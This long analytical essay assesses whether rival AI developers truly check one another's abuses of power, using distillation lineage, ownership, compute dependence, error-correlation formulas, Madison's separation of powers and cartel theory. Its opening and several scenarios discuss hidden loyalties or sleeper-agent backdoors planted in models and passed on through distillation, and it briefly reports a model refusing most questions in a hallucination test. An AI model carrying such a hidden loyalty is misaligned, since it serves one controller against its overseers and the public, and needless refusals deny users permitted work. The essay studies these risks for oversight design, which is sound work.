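A liking for wolves is far simpler than a loyalty that requires a model to recognise a coup, choose the right moment and survive testing. On this evidence, a loyalty planted in Claude would probably not reach Kimi intact through distillation, though nobody has tested it. Shared starting weights would make the transfer much easier, because planting the loyalty in the original model would plant it in both. Simple versions of such loyalties already exist, and Forethought points to demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

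### Choosing who audits whom

When one model learns from another, it weakens audits in only one direction. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive planted a loyalty in Claude. If the agencies' account is right, Kimi K3 might have inherited that loyalty, so Moonshot would be a doubtful auditor if it relied on Kimi K3, and Google would be a better one. If Moonshot's head planted a loyalty in Kimi instead, the link would not weaken an audit by Anthropic, because Claude learned nothing from Kimi. Moonshot would have one advantage in auditing Claude, though. If it had collected millions of Claude's answers, it could search them for odd behaviour.

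Auditors can also make up for using related models by varying their people and methods. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for failures that would hit every copy of a backup system and change the designs to avoid them, rather than trusting chance to make the copies different. Auditors could do the same by dividing up the methods, with one examining the training data and code, another studying the model's internal workings, and another trying inputs that might trigger the loyalty. Forethought recommends scrutinising the model, the data and the code, and having several independent groups test how models behave. If two companies ran the same kind of test with similar models, the second would add little to the first.

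An extra model's value for defence depends on which other models miss the same flaws. If a court's AI and the controller's AI both miss a hole in the court's software, the hole does no harm until someone else finds it. But if two rivals defend the court and both miss a hole that the controller's AI finds, the second rival adds no protection against it. A defender therefore gains most from a model that differs from the other defenders' models, even if it resembles the attacker's.

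### Sharing errors and sharing a plot

None of these studies measured whether models would help someone seize power. Two models might choose the same wrong answer in chemistry and still respond differently to an order to arrest a legislature, because that response depends on what each company trained its model to refuse. Models that make different errors might also respond to that order in the same way. Shared errors are therefore much weaker evidence about what rivals' models would agree to do than about what they would miss.

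Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but as models improve, a larger share of their apparent shared errors could be mistakes in the test. Likewise, several capable models that all call a system safe may be right. An outsider can tell only by planting known flaws in test models and counting how many each auditor finds.

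### A lineage checklist

A model's ancestry matters only for tasks that use the model. A company can refuse a president, or publish a document that an employee found, whatever its model descends from. For auditing, defence and supplying others, which do use models, the answers to these questions show whether a second developer adds anything.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
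| Does one model start from the other's weights, or do both start from a third party's? | Licences, technical reports, near-identical errors | Count the two as one |
| Did one model train on the other's answers? | Court testimony, government advisories, companies' complaints | Count both, but don't rely on the student alone to audit its teacher |
| Do the same contractors supply training examples or run safety tests for both? | Contracts, safety reports, incident reports | Count the two as one for flaws the contractor could plant or miss |
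| Do the models share more errors than chance predicts? | Question-by-question benchmark results | Count both, but lower the estimated chance that one catches what the other misses |
| Do both models comply with the same requests to help someone seize power? | A common set of such requests, run by an outside tester | Don't count either model's refusals as a safeguard against those requests |
| Can the developer's staff audit without their own model? | Tools, methods and past results on planted flaws | Give less weight to shared lineage when judging its audits |

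Judging by the public allegations, all nine developers pass the first question, since the complaints are about distillation, not copied weights. The contractor question is harder for outsiders to answer because developers rarely disclose who wrote their training examples.

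## Combine the five tests into an effective number

Each of the five tests finds a different kind of link between rivals, but judging a particular abuse requires knowing the links' combined effect. A direct way to measure it is to extend the search in the example of four developers on three clouds to include owners and governments, and find the smallest group of actors that could silence every rival. If a single actor could do it, six rivals may protect the public little better than one.

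### Seven developers against the five tests

The table uses an eight-month cut-off, which leaves seven developers based on Epoch AI's June 2026 scores. xAI was at least ten months behind, so it is not counted as a rival, though its parent SpaceX still matters as one of Anthropic's suppliers. Most entries describe 2026, so anyone reusing the table should check them again.

| Developer | Who directs it | Who could cut its computing | Government | Staff | Model lineage |
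|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google or SpaceX could force it to ration, but neither could stop it alone | United States | Founders left OpenAI | No alleged copying |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft and Amazon together could weaken it | United States | Former staff work at most American rivals | No alleged copying |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Hard to cut off | United States, partly Britain | Separate origin | No alleged copying |
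| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Hard to cut off, since it owns data centres | United States | Chief scientist came from OpenAI in 2025 | No alleged copying |
| Alibaba | Its own management | US export controls limit its chips | China | No reported ties to American rivals | Allegedly trained on American models' answers |
| Zhipu | Its own management | US export controls limit its chips | China | Grew out of Tsinghua University | Allegedly trained on GPT-5.5's answers |
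| Moonshot | Its own management; Alibaba held about 36% in 2024 | US export controls limit its chips | China | Founder did research at Google and Facebook | Allegedly trained on Claude's answers |

### Who would have to be captured

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive plants a hidden loyalty in a model that the army buys. The other six developers could expose him. Testing a model takes few chips, so the computing column doesn't matter. Anthropic's founders could keep Anthropic quiet, Page and Brin could do the same at Google, and Zuckerberg could at Meta. Beijing could silence all three Chinese developers. The plotter would therefore have to bribe, threaten or persuade four actors. If he could get the president to silence the American companies, he would need only two, the president and Beijing.

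The other columns can matter for a different abuse. Suppose Google's leaders withdraw their AI from newspapers that criticise them, and rivals try to keep the newspapers supplied. Anthropic depends heavily on Google's chips and might have to turn new customers away if Google withheld them. Anthropic would then drop out without having been captured, and Google's leaders would only have to win over OpenAI, Meta and Beijing.

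A president who wants to cut off his opponents' access to AI may already command the four American developers, in which case he needs only Beijing's cooperation. If developers more than five months behind the leader didn't count, he wouldn't need Beijing either, because no Chinese developer would be close enough. If the courts protected the American companies, he would have to win over all four as well as Beijing.

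If a task needs k of n independent rivals, the controller must capture n − k + 1 of them to prevent it. Exposure needs only one rival, so the controller must capture all n, but refusal needs all n, so capturing one is enough. For example, a president who wants software to track his opponents has to win over only one developer. When rivals share owners, suppliers or governments, the formula gives too high a number, and one has to search the table instead.

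| Controller and abuse | Rivals' task | Actors to capture | Actors to capture if Washington can't silence companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive plants a hidden loyalty | Expose it | 2 | 4 |
| Google's leaders withdraw AI from critics | Supply the critics | 2 | 3 |
| US president cuts off his opponents | Supply the opponents | 1 | 5 |
| US president wants software to track opponents | Refuse | 1 | 1 |

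The supply figures assume that one remaining rival could serve everyone who needs it. If it took two rivals, the controller could leave one American company alone, so the figures in the last column would fall from 3 and 5 to 2 and 4. Those in the column before it would stay at 2 and 1, because the controller would still need Beijing, which can silence three rivals, and Google's leaders would also have to silence OpenAI or Meta.

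The table also helps identify which missing facts are worth looking for. Nobody outside the two companies may know whether Alibaba can still block decisions at Moonshot, but the answer wouldn't change any of these numbers, since Beijing can silence both. Three of the four rows depend on whether American courts would protect a company that defied the president.

### What the smallest set leaves out

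Engineers use the same kind of search to find how a machine could fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses the term "minimal cut set" for a smallest combination of events that can cause a failure. A set with only one event is often a weak link that designers should fix. A set of identical parts is also suspicious, because a single manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once.

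Engineers also rank these sets by probability, which can give a different order from ranking them by size. If actors decide independently, two who each have a 10% chance of giving in will both do so 1% of the time. Three who each have a 30% chance will all give in 2.7% of the time, so the larger set is the greater danger. In the hidden-loyalty example, the probability depends on how hard it would be for OpenAI's chief executive to win over two governments. If he had a 10% chance with Washington and an independent 20% chance with Beijing, he would win over both 2% of the time.

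The count treats a company as silent once its leaders are, but an employee might still leak the evidence, so capturing the leaders of four companies may not be enough to suppress it. But a rival may also fail as a check without being captured, because its staff never notice the abuse or don't mind it.

Similar searches have exposed weak points in systems that looked decentralized. In *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee studied Bitcoin and Ethereum in 2017. They counted the fewest parties needed to control 51% of each part of a network, and used the lowest count as the measure for the whole network. It was 1 for both, because a single program ran on most of each network's computers.

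They warn that the result depends on which parts one considers essential. Anyone who thinks Ethereum couldn't do without its founder, Vitalik Buterin, would get a 1 for that reason alone. Counting countries instead would also give Bitcoin a 1, since a Chinese crackdown on mining would have affected over half of that mining. The AI table has the same weakness, because someone has to decide whether Washington could silence four companies.

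### Why a total score misleads

Comparing industries by how many of the five tests they pass can be misleading. Suppose five developers in one country have separate owners, suppliers, staff and model lineages, so they pass four. Another five are in five countries and have separate owners, but they rent from the same cloud company, their staff trained together, and all their models start from the same weights, so they pass two.

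Neither industry's total score predicts how well it would resist both government pressure and sabotage. A president who wanted to suppress a leaked document could order all five developers in the higher-scoring industry to keep quiet. In the lower-scoring industry he could order only one, and would need the help of four foreign governments to silence the rest. But if someone had planted a hidden loyalty in the weights that the lower-scoring industry's developers share, all five of their models could be compromised at once, while the higher-scoring industry would probably lose only one.

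Averages and indexes can also hide the weak point. Srinivasan and Lee give an invented example of a network with 1,000 exchanges and 10 miners. The exchanges are more unequal in size than the miners, so they score worse on a standard index of inequality. Yet an attacker would need to compromise only 3 miners, compared with 57 exchanges.

The problem also arises when engineers combine safety measures within one AI system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI safe with seven ways they can fail. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would protect no better than using one. Their combined protection depends on which failures they share, and we can't learn that by counting techniques.

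### Why extra developers add less and less

Deliberate capture is one way for rivals to fail together. They may also make the same mistake, and a formula from survey research shows how quickly this reduces the value of numbers. A pollster who interviews six members of one family learns less than one who interviews six strangers. Leslie Kish, a statistician, worked out in 1965 how many strangers the family is worth:

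effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people, or developers, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

The formula comes from the variance of an average of several estimates. Suppose six auditors each estimate how dangerous a model is, and each estimate has a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of 1/6. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is (1 + 5r)/6. With r = 0.5 it is 3.5/6, or about 1/1.7, which is the variance of an average of about 1.7 independent auditors' estimates.

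| Correlation | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many developers there are. If the correlation r is 0.5, going from six developers to twelve raises the effective number from 1.7 to 1.8. Halving the correlation to 0.25 with six developers would raise it from 1.7 to 2.7. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies such limits for estimates with normally distributed errors and calls them "remarkably low".

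Nobody has measured these correlations for AI developers acting as checks on power, so the values in the table are illustrations. The nearest evidence concerns their models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

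Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with older models. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

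Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. A rival whose engineers can examine a model without their own AI may therefore add more independence than another AI audit.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Kish's formula assumes every pair has the same correlation, or at least that the average represents the pairs well. Chinese and American developers probably don't fit that assumption, since a presidential order, for example, would affect one group and not the other. Hossain and colleagues found that a shared weakness in a small group of judges can lower the average correlation while making the majority's decisions less reliable.

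A high effective number also doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

The effective number is a bigger problem for exposure, because it describes an average of verdicts, while exposure takes only one rival to speak. Suppose six developers each have a 30% chance of exposing an abuse. Half the time they all make the same choice, and otherwise each decides independently. The correlation between their choices is then 0.5, so the effective number is 1.7. Putting 1.7 into the exposure formula gives 46%, but the true chance that at least one speaks is 59%. The effective number is useful for judging how much to trust several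 audits that agree, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will expose an abuse.

### When one cause makes every rival fail

Reliability engineers have a simpler model for systems that need only one working part. Karl Fleming introduced this beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it may be the most widely used of its kind. It divides each part's failures into those that affect that part alone and those with a common cause, which affect every part at once. Beta is the share with a common cause.

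Suppose each rival fails to act against an abuse 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause. The common cause then strikes 1% of the time, and each rival fails for reasons of its own 9% of the time. To a close approximation, the chance that all n rivals fail is

0.01 + 0.09ⁿ

If each rival has a 10% chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from a cause shared by all of them, the chance that they all fail is 1.07% with three rivals and 1.00% with five. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.1% with three and 0.001% with five. Even this small shared cause therefore removes nearly all the benefit of going from three rivals to five, which would otherwise make joint failure a hundred times less likely.

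| Share of failures with a common cause | Three rivals all fail | Five rivals all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

The model assumes that all parts are alike and that a common cause disables all of them. Engineers set beta by judgement, from a checklist, or from records of past failures. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives a beta of 1 to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches they control. An older checklist from 1987 goes up to 30% for the worst designs. Critics find the IEC checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary, and both checklists were made for machinery, so they can only suggest a range to try.

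For AI developers, 10% may be too low. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure, such as a flood, from what exposes all the parts to it, such as being in the same room. The five tests look for what rivals have in common. The root cause may be a controller who, unlike a flood, deliberately looks for the same things. If a president can silence every American developer with one order, the chance that they all fail is the chance that the order works, however reliable each would otherwise be.

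The assumed 10% failure rate is also generous to the rivals. Earlier illustrations gave each developer only a 30% chance of exposing an abuse, so it fails 70% of the time. The simple sum is no longer accurate at such high rates. If s is the chance of the common cause and f is each rival's total chance of failing, the exact formula is

chance that all fail = s + (1 − s) × ((f − s) ÷ (1 − s))ⁿ

With a tenth of failures shared, s is 7%. Five rivals all stay silent 20% of the time, compared with 17% if they were independent. For ten rivals, the figures are 9% and 3%. When each rival is unlikely to speak, adding rivals still helps a good deal, and making each one more willing to speak may help more than making them more independent. Once each rival is reliable, shared causes account for most of the remaining chance that all of them stay silent.

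### Which new developer would help most

Adding an eighth developer can raise the number of actors a controller must capture or leave it unchanged. The last column of the table assumes the president can command every American company. Each newcomer has its own owner and is close enough to the leader to count.

| Newcomer | OpenAI's chief executive plants a loyalty, Washington neutral | Same plot, Washington on his side | President cuts off opponents |
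|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese developer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| American developer | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| French developer renting American computers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| French developer with its own computers | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A developer in a new country helps most in these cases, but it helps in all three only if it owns its computers, because the president could cut off rented American ones. If Google's leaders were the controller, a new supplier that could quickly replace Google's chips would help as much as a new developer, since it would keep Anthropic in business as a rival.

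A new model lineage doesn't change any of these counts, but it makes audits more informative. Suppose the errors in five developers' audits have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, so together the audits count as 1.67 independent ones. Adding a sixth developer with the same correlation raises this to 1.71, while adding one whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the others' raises it to 2.12.

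The beta-factor model gives the clearest reason to prefer a new rival that doesn't share the others' common cause of failure. If three rivals each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause, all three fail together 1.07% of the time. Adding a fourth rival exposed to the same cause lowers this to 1.01%, and adding more like it can never bring it below 1%. Adding a fourth rival that the common cause can't affect lowers it to 0.54% even if that rival fails half the time, and to 0.11% if it is as reliable as the others.

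A developer in a new country is not automatically such an outsider. If Mistral caught up, it could still depend on American clouds or on the answers of American models, and its investors might include a rival's main supplier. It would have to go through the same five tests before anyone added it to the table.

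## Check that rivals have the motive and the means to object

A developer can pass all five tests of independence and still not object to what a rival does, because its leader sees no advantage in objecting or has no way to act on what they know. The designers of the United States government faced the same problem when they divided power among separate bodies and had to explain why any of those bodies would resist the others.

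### Madison's doubts about written limits

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, defended it in newspaper essays in early 1788, while New York was deciding whether to ratify it. Critics complained that the Constitution mixed the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. Madison replied in *Federalist No. 47* that a limited overlap does not make one branch a tyrant. The Constitution Center's *The Separation of Powers* quotes his warning that putting all three powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny."

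*The Federalist 48* goes further and argues that some overlap is necessary, because the separation of powers will fail in practice unless each branch has some constitutional control over the others. Madison thought it would not be enough to mark the boundaries precisely on paper and trust these "parchment barriers". The usage limits in a Pentagon contract and the White House accord are barriers of this kind.

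Madison's remedy, in *The Federalist 51*, is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. An official who defends the powers of his office then also defends his own standing, so nobody has to count on his virtue. Madison added that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. They should also not depend on another branch for their pay, or their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The ownership and computing tests apply much the same conditions to AI developers.

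Madison allowed an exception for judges. Other branches appoint them, but he argued that permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever chose them. So if a company picks an outside inspector, the inspector might still be independent of it, provided the company can't dismiss him.

Madison also considered giving the president an absolute veto over legislation and decided that it would be neither safe nor sufficient. A president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic resembled the worry about abuse. But a company head with a veto over an army's software might also be too afraid to use it against a popular president.

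Madison also argues in the essay that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom unite to oppress the rest. He was counting different interests, so his argument favors having many AI developers only if their interests differ, and ten companies that all depend on government contracts would count as one interest.

### When one party holds every branch

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (Harvard Law Review, 2006; summarised in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that Madison's mechanism doesn't work as he described it. When the same party holds the presidency and Congress, the branches keep their legal powers to check each other but leave them unused. Members of Congress gain little by defending their institution against a president whose success helps them win elections. One party has controlled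 both more often than not since 1832. Varol (2017), a commentator on constitutional law, adds that under one-party control presidential vetoes "virtually disappear" and Congress hands more power to the executive.

Levinson and Pildes don't expect the courts to provide the missing check on a president when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Judges tend to uphold a president's actions if Congress has authorised them or stayed silent, so "strongly independent judicial review may be possible only when least necessary". They propose giving the minority party oversight tools during such periods.

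Others think they overstate the case. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who praised the article, pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried, with little success, to protect Congress's powers against a Republican president. Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars of this school underestimate fights within parties. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is a more recent counterexample, because it came when Republicans held both houses of Congress. A month later, though, the appeals court in Washington sided with the administration.

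For AI developers, this means looking beyond legal separateness to what each one gains or loses when the controller succeeds. Companies with different owners, suppliers and staff can still behave like a Congress of the president's party if they all expect to prosper under him. A developer also needs both proof and someone willing to hear it. Evidence against a president is worth more when a congressional committee controlled by his opponents can demand documents, as the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will be able to do.

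### What one developer can do to another

A rival has roughly five ways to act against a company head who abuses his models.

| Action | What the rival needs | When profit favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evidence | Proof that outsiders can repeat | The controller's customers would switch to the rival |
| Test the controller's models | Access to them | The results make the rival's own models look safer |
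| Sue | A legal injury to itself | It could win damages or stop unfair competition |
| Refuse supply | Something the controller can't quickly replace, such as computers | It can sell the same capacity to someone else |
| Serve the controller's customers | Spare computing power | Nearly always |

In a lawsuit, courts can make people answer questions under oath, as Musk had to do about Grok's training. But a company can normally sue only over harm to itself. If an army's software secretly obeyed OpenAI's chief executive, the injured party would be the government, and Google might struggle to bring a case unless it could show lost sales.

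Publishing is cheaper and quicker, but whether it is profitable depends on how customers respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that exposing a hidden loyalty would cost the leading company $10 billion in profit. A rival that captures 30% of this gains $3 billion. If it loses $1 billion because some of its own customers give up on AI, and another $0.5 billion to lawsuits and cancelled partnerships, it is still $1.5 billion better off. But if customers can't tell whose models are safe, the rival might capture only 10% and lose $1.5 billion from its own customers. With the same $0.5 billion in other costs, it would end up $1 billion worse off. Forethought makes a similar reservation about competition on safety, which rewards safer systems only as far as customers want them and can recognise them. A rival that owns a stake in the controller's company has even less motive to publish.

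This arithmetic works only when the controller is a competitor. In the seven-developer example, Anthropic, Google and Meta have both a motive and the means to expose OpenAI's chief executive. Exposing a president wins no customers, and he can retaliate more severely than a competitor because he can cancel contracts, withhold licences and open investigations. The same companies could supply a president's opponents, but their subscriptions would be worth far less than what he could take away. Any motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as staff who object, foreign customers who would leave, or a chief executive's fear that the president will take his company next.

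### Testing by consent

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly tested each other's models once. In the early summer of 2025, each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help testers who posed as people with harmful aims. OpenAI reported that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. Both companies loosened some safeguards so that the tests could run.

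The exercise is good evidence that a rival's engineers can find faults and will report them publicly, but weak evidence about what would happen if a controller had something to hide. Each company had agreed to the tests, the models were already on sale, and neither company reported checking whether the other's leaders had planted a loyalty. A company can also withdraw its consent. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, although Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue. A company head who had planted a loyalty could close the accounts of any rival that came close to finding it, and cite a similar breach of terms.

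In September 2026 Dario Amodei offered a way around the problem of access. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction while saying the details still needed work, but neither statement was a commitment.

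Embedded evaluators would close the largest gap in the means of exposure because they would see what rivals can't, including models that a company keeps in-house for months. But Amodei modeled the pledge on bank supervision, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who displeases it. The supervisor can also escalate in known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Embedded evaluators would have a desk and a right to publish, but no power to stop anything.

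Power alone would not be enough either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. In Madison's terms, the regulator had the means to act but not a strong enough motive.

### A market has no veto

Competitors in a market can win customers from each other, but they can't forbid each other to do anything. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI was about to train a disloyal model, it could publish what it knew, sue and advertise, but OpenAI could still go ahead. A constitution gives some bodies the power to block others, as when a court strikes down an order or a legislature withholds money.

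Forethought prefers competition to rules for a single project for the same reason Madison distrusted "parchment barriers," or written limits on power. But wanting to survive gives a competitor only a motive to resist, without the power to stop anyone. A designed veto supplies that power, though its holder may not care to use it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to combine motive and means. They write that today companies build, evaluators check, and nobody outside a company has the authority to stop it. They would place a team of inspectors in each laboratory and pay them from a fund that every participating laboratory contributes to, so that no company pays its own. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. One person, who doesn't report to the chief executive, could halt actions on a short published list,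 such as starting a training run above a certain size.

They would also limit this emergency stop. Only the independent body could extend it, the company would have a fast right of appeal, and anyone who overrode it would have to give their name and reason publicly. This is the kind of qualified veto that Madison preferred to an absolute one. The arrangement could begin as a contract that takes effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, because a company that bound itself alone would fall behind. They admit that a company facing the loss of years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so in the end they want a law.

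Competitors have policed each other before. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. The banks had a motive, since a panic at one could bring down the others, and expulsion gave them a means. AI developers have no such association. Their closest equivalent to expulsion is that a few of them could stop renting computers to rivals.

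Others would spread the power to say no well beyond the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues list investors, legislatures that can attach conditions to military budgets, and hospitals and banks that can refuse to buy. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks among four actors: the people, the state, enterprises, and certain advanced AI systems. The paper calls AI an actor to describe what it does in society, without implying anything about whether it is a person.

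The plan's fourth actor is a poor check on the abuses considered here. Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own", but an AI that puts one man's instructions above everything else has his will, so treating it as a separate check would count him twice. The plan also assumes a liberal democracy with working institutions, and a usurper would be trying to remove them.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

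When no one has the job of objecting, each rival can hope that another will do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group suffers if nobody acts, and any one member can prevent this by acting, but whoever acts bears a burden that the rest avoid. The earlier exposure formula does not account for developers holding back for this reason.

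Let c be the cost of speaking, as a fraction of what each firm would lose if everyone kept silent. A firm that speaks pays c for certain. A firm that keeps quiet loses everything if all the others keep quiet too. If each of n firms stays silent with probability s, the chance that all the others do is sⁿ⁻¹. When firms are alike and choose at the same time, they settle where both options cost the same, so

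sⁿ⁻¹ = c

The chance that nobody speaks is sⁿ, which gives

chance of silence = c^(n ÷ (n − 1))

If a firm loses a fifth as much by speaking as it would if every firm stayed silent, c is 0.2. A single firm would always speak, because it could not rely on another to do so. With two firms, each speaks 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 0.2², or 4%. With three, each speaks 55% of the time, and the chance that all stay silent rises to 9%. With five, each speaks 33% of the time, and that chance is 13%. It keeps rising towards 20% as more firms join.

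So far we have assumed that every firm knows about the abuse. Firms may miss it, which is the best reason for having several. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of noticing, independently, and a firm that notices can't tell whether others have. The table gives the chance that no firm speaks up when, as before, speaking up harms a firm a fifth as much as silence would. The last column repeats the earlier calculation, in which every firm that notices speaks up.

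| Developers | All notice, and each may wait for others | Each notices 30% of the time, and may wait for others | Each notices 30% of the time, and always speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 9% | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| 20 | 18% | 18% | 0.1% |

With up to five developers, the option of waiting for another firm to object makes no difference, because a firm that notices a problem can't rely on another having noticed it too. The chance that no one objects is lowest with six developers, at about 14%, and then rises slowly. Under the old formula, ten developers would cut it to 3%. Different made-up numbers would shift the minimum, but there would still be one.

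Experiments support only part of the theory. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But the drop was too small to offset the greater number of potential volunteers, so larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. They attributed the difference from the theory to random variation in how players weigh the costs. If developers behave like these players, a seventh or a tenth developer still helps, though by less than the old formula implies. Players in a laboratory risk small sums and know exactly what they will lose if nobody volunteers. An executive who has found an odd pattern in a rival's model knows neither what he risks by speaking up nor what will happen if he stays silent, so he has better excuses to wait.

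Real developers also have unequal incentives. One that would profit from speaking has no dilemma, so a single such competitor may be a better check than several with little to gain. Legal protection could help too. If it halved what a firm loses by speaking, from a fifth to a tenth of what it loses when every firm stays silent, the chance that five informed firms all stay silent would fall from 13% to 6%. In this model, no number of extra firms would achieve that reduction.

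The other remedy is to assign the job of checking to a specific rival. Before a rocket launch, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, the controller asks every station in turn, and one "no-go" stops the countdown. Because each station must answer, none can assume that another will mention a problem. An AI equivalent would assign each developer's models to one rival for a year and require that rival to publish a verdict, even if it finds nothing. The rival would know that others would notice if it stayed silent.

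### Motive and means, rival by rival

A developer that lacks either the motive or the means to object to a given abuse should not count as a check on that abuse, however independent it is. Motive and means depend on who the controller is, so the checklist needs to be filled in again for each controller.

| Question | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: does it gain if this controller loses? | Overlap in customers, stakes in his company | He is its largest customer, or its partner |
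| Motive: what can he take from it? | Contracts, licences, open investigations, rented computers | It couldn't survive losing them |
| Motive: is speaking up anyone's job? | Audit assignments, named officers | Everyone may object and nobody has to |
| Means: can it reach the evidence? | Terms of service, test agreements, security clearances | He can end its access at will |
| Means: can it make anything stop? | Supply contracts, grounds to sue, stop clauses | It can only publish |
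| Means: will anyone with power listen? | Courts, legislative committees, the foreign press | The controller's allies run all of them |
| Both: has it ever done this? | Published findings about rivals, refusals, tested stops | No case on record |

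## Choose the number from evidence on cartels and the balance of power

A rival with good reason to object to an abuse may still accept a deal that benefits it more than objecting would. The heads of the leading AI developers could agree to keep quiet about flaws in each other's models, to cut off the same critics, or to share power. Economists call such cooperation collusion. It can be open, when rivals explicitly agree, or tacit, when each goes along with the others without discussing it.

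Collusion gets harder as the number of companies grows, and economists have tried to find the number at which it breaks down. Scholars of international relations similarly disagree about how many great powers it takes to stop one of them from dominating the rest, with answers ranging from two to five. Neither group was studying AI companies, so the reasoning behind each number matters more than the number itself.

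### Why a fifth company stays outside

In his 1973 paper *A simple model of imperfect competition*, the economist Reinhard Selten concluded that five is the dividing line between a small group of competitors and a large one. In his model, identical companies sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more. Each company first decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to join talks about limiting sales. Those that join can sign a binding agreement. Then every company, inside or outside the cartel, chooses how much to sell.

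Selten chose units that make the profit on each item equal to 1 minus the total quantity sold. If all n companies join the cartel, they do best by selling 1/2 between them, which earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in total, or 1/(4n) each. If one company stays out while the others still limit their combined sales to 1/2, the outsider does best by selling 1/4. That lowers the profit per item to 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, however many members the cartel has.

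| Companies | Member's profit if all join | Outsider's profit | Chance that a cartel forms | Chance that everyone joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/16 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 22% | 4% |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1% | Under 0.01% |

With five companies, it pays to stay outside the cartel and let the others restrict output. Most cartels that still form have four members, and the one outsider earns twice as much as each of them.

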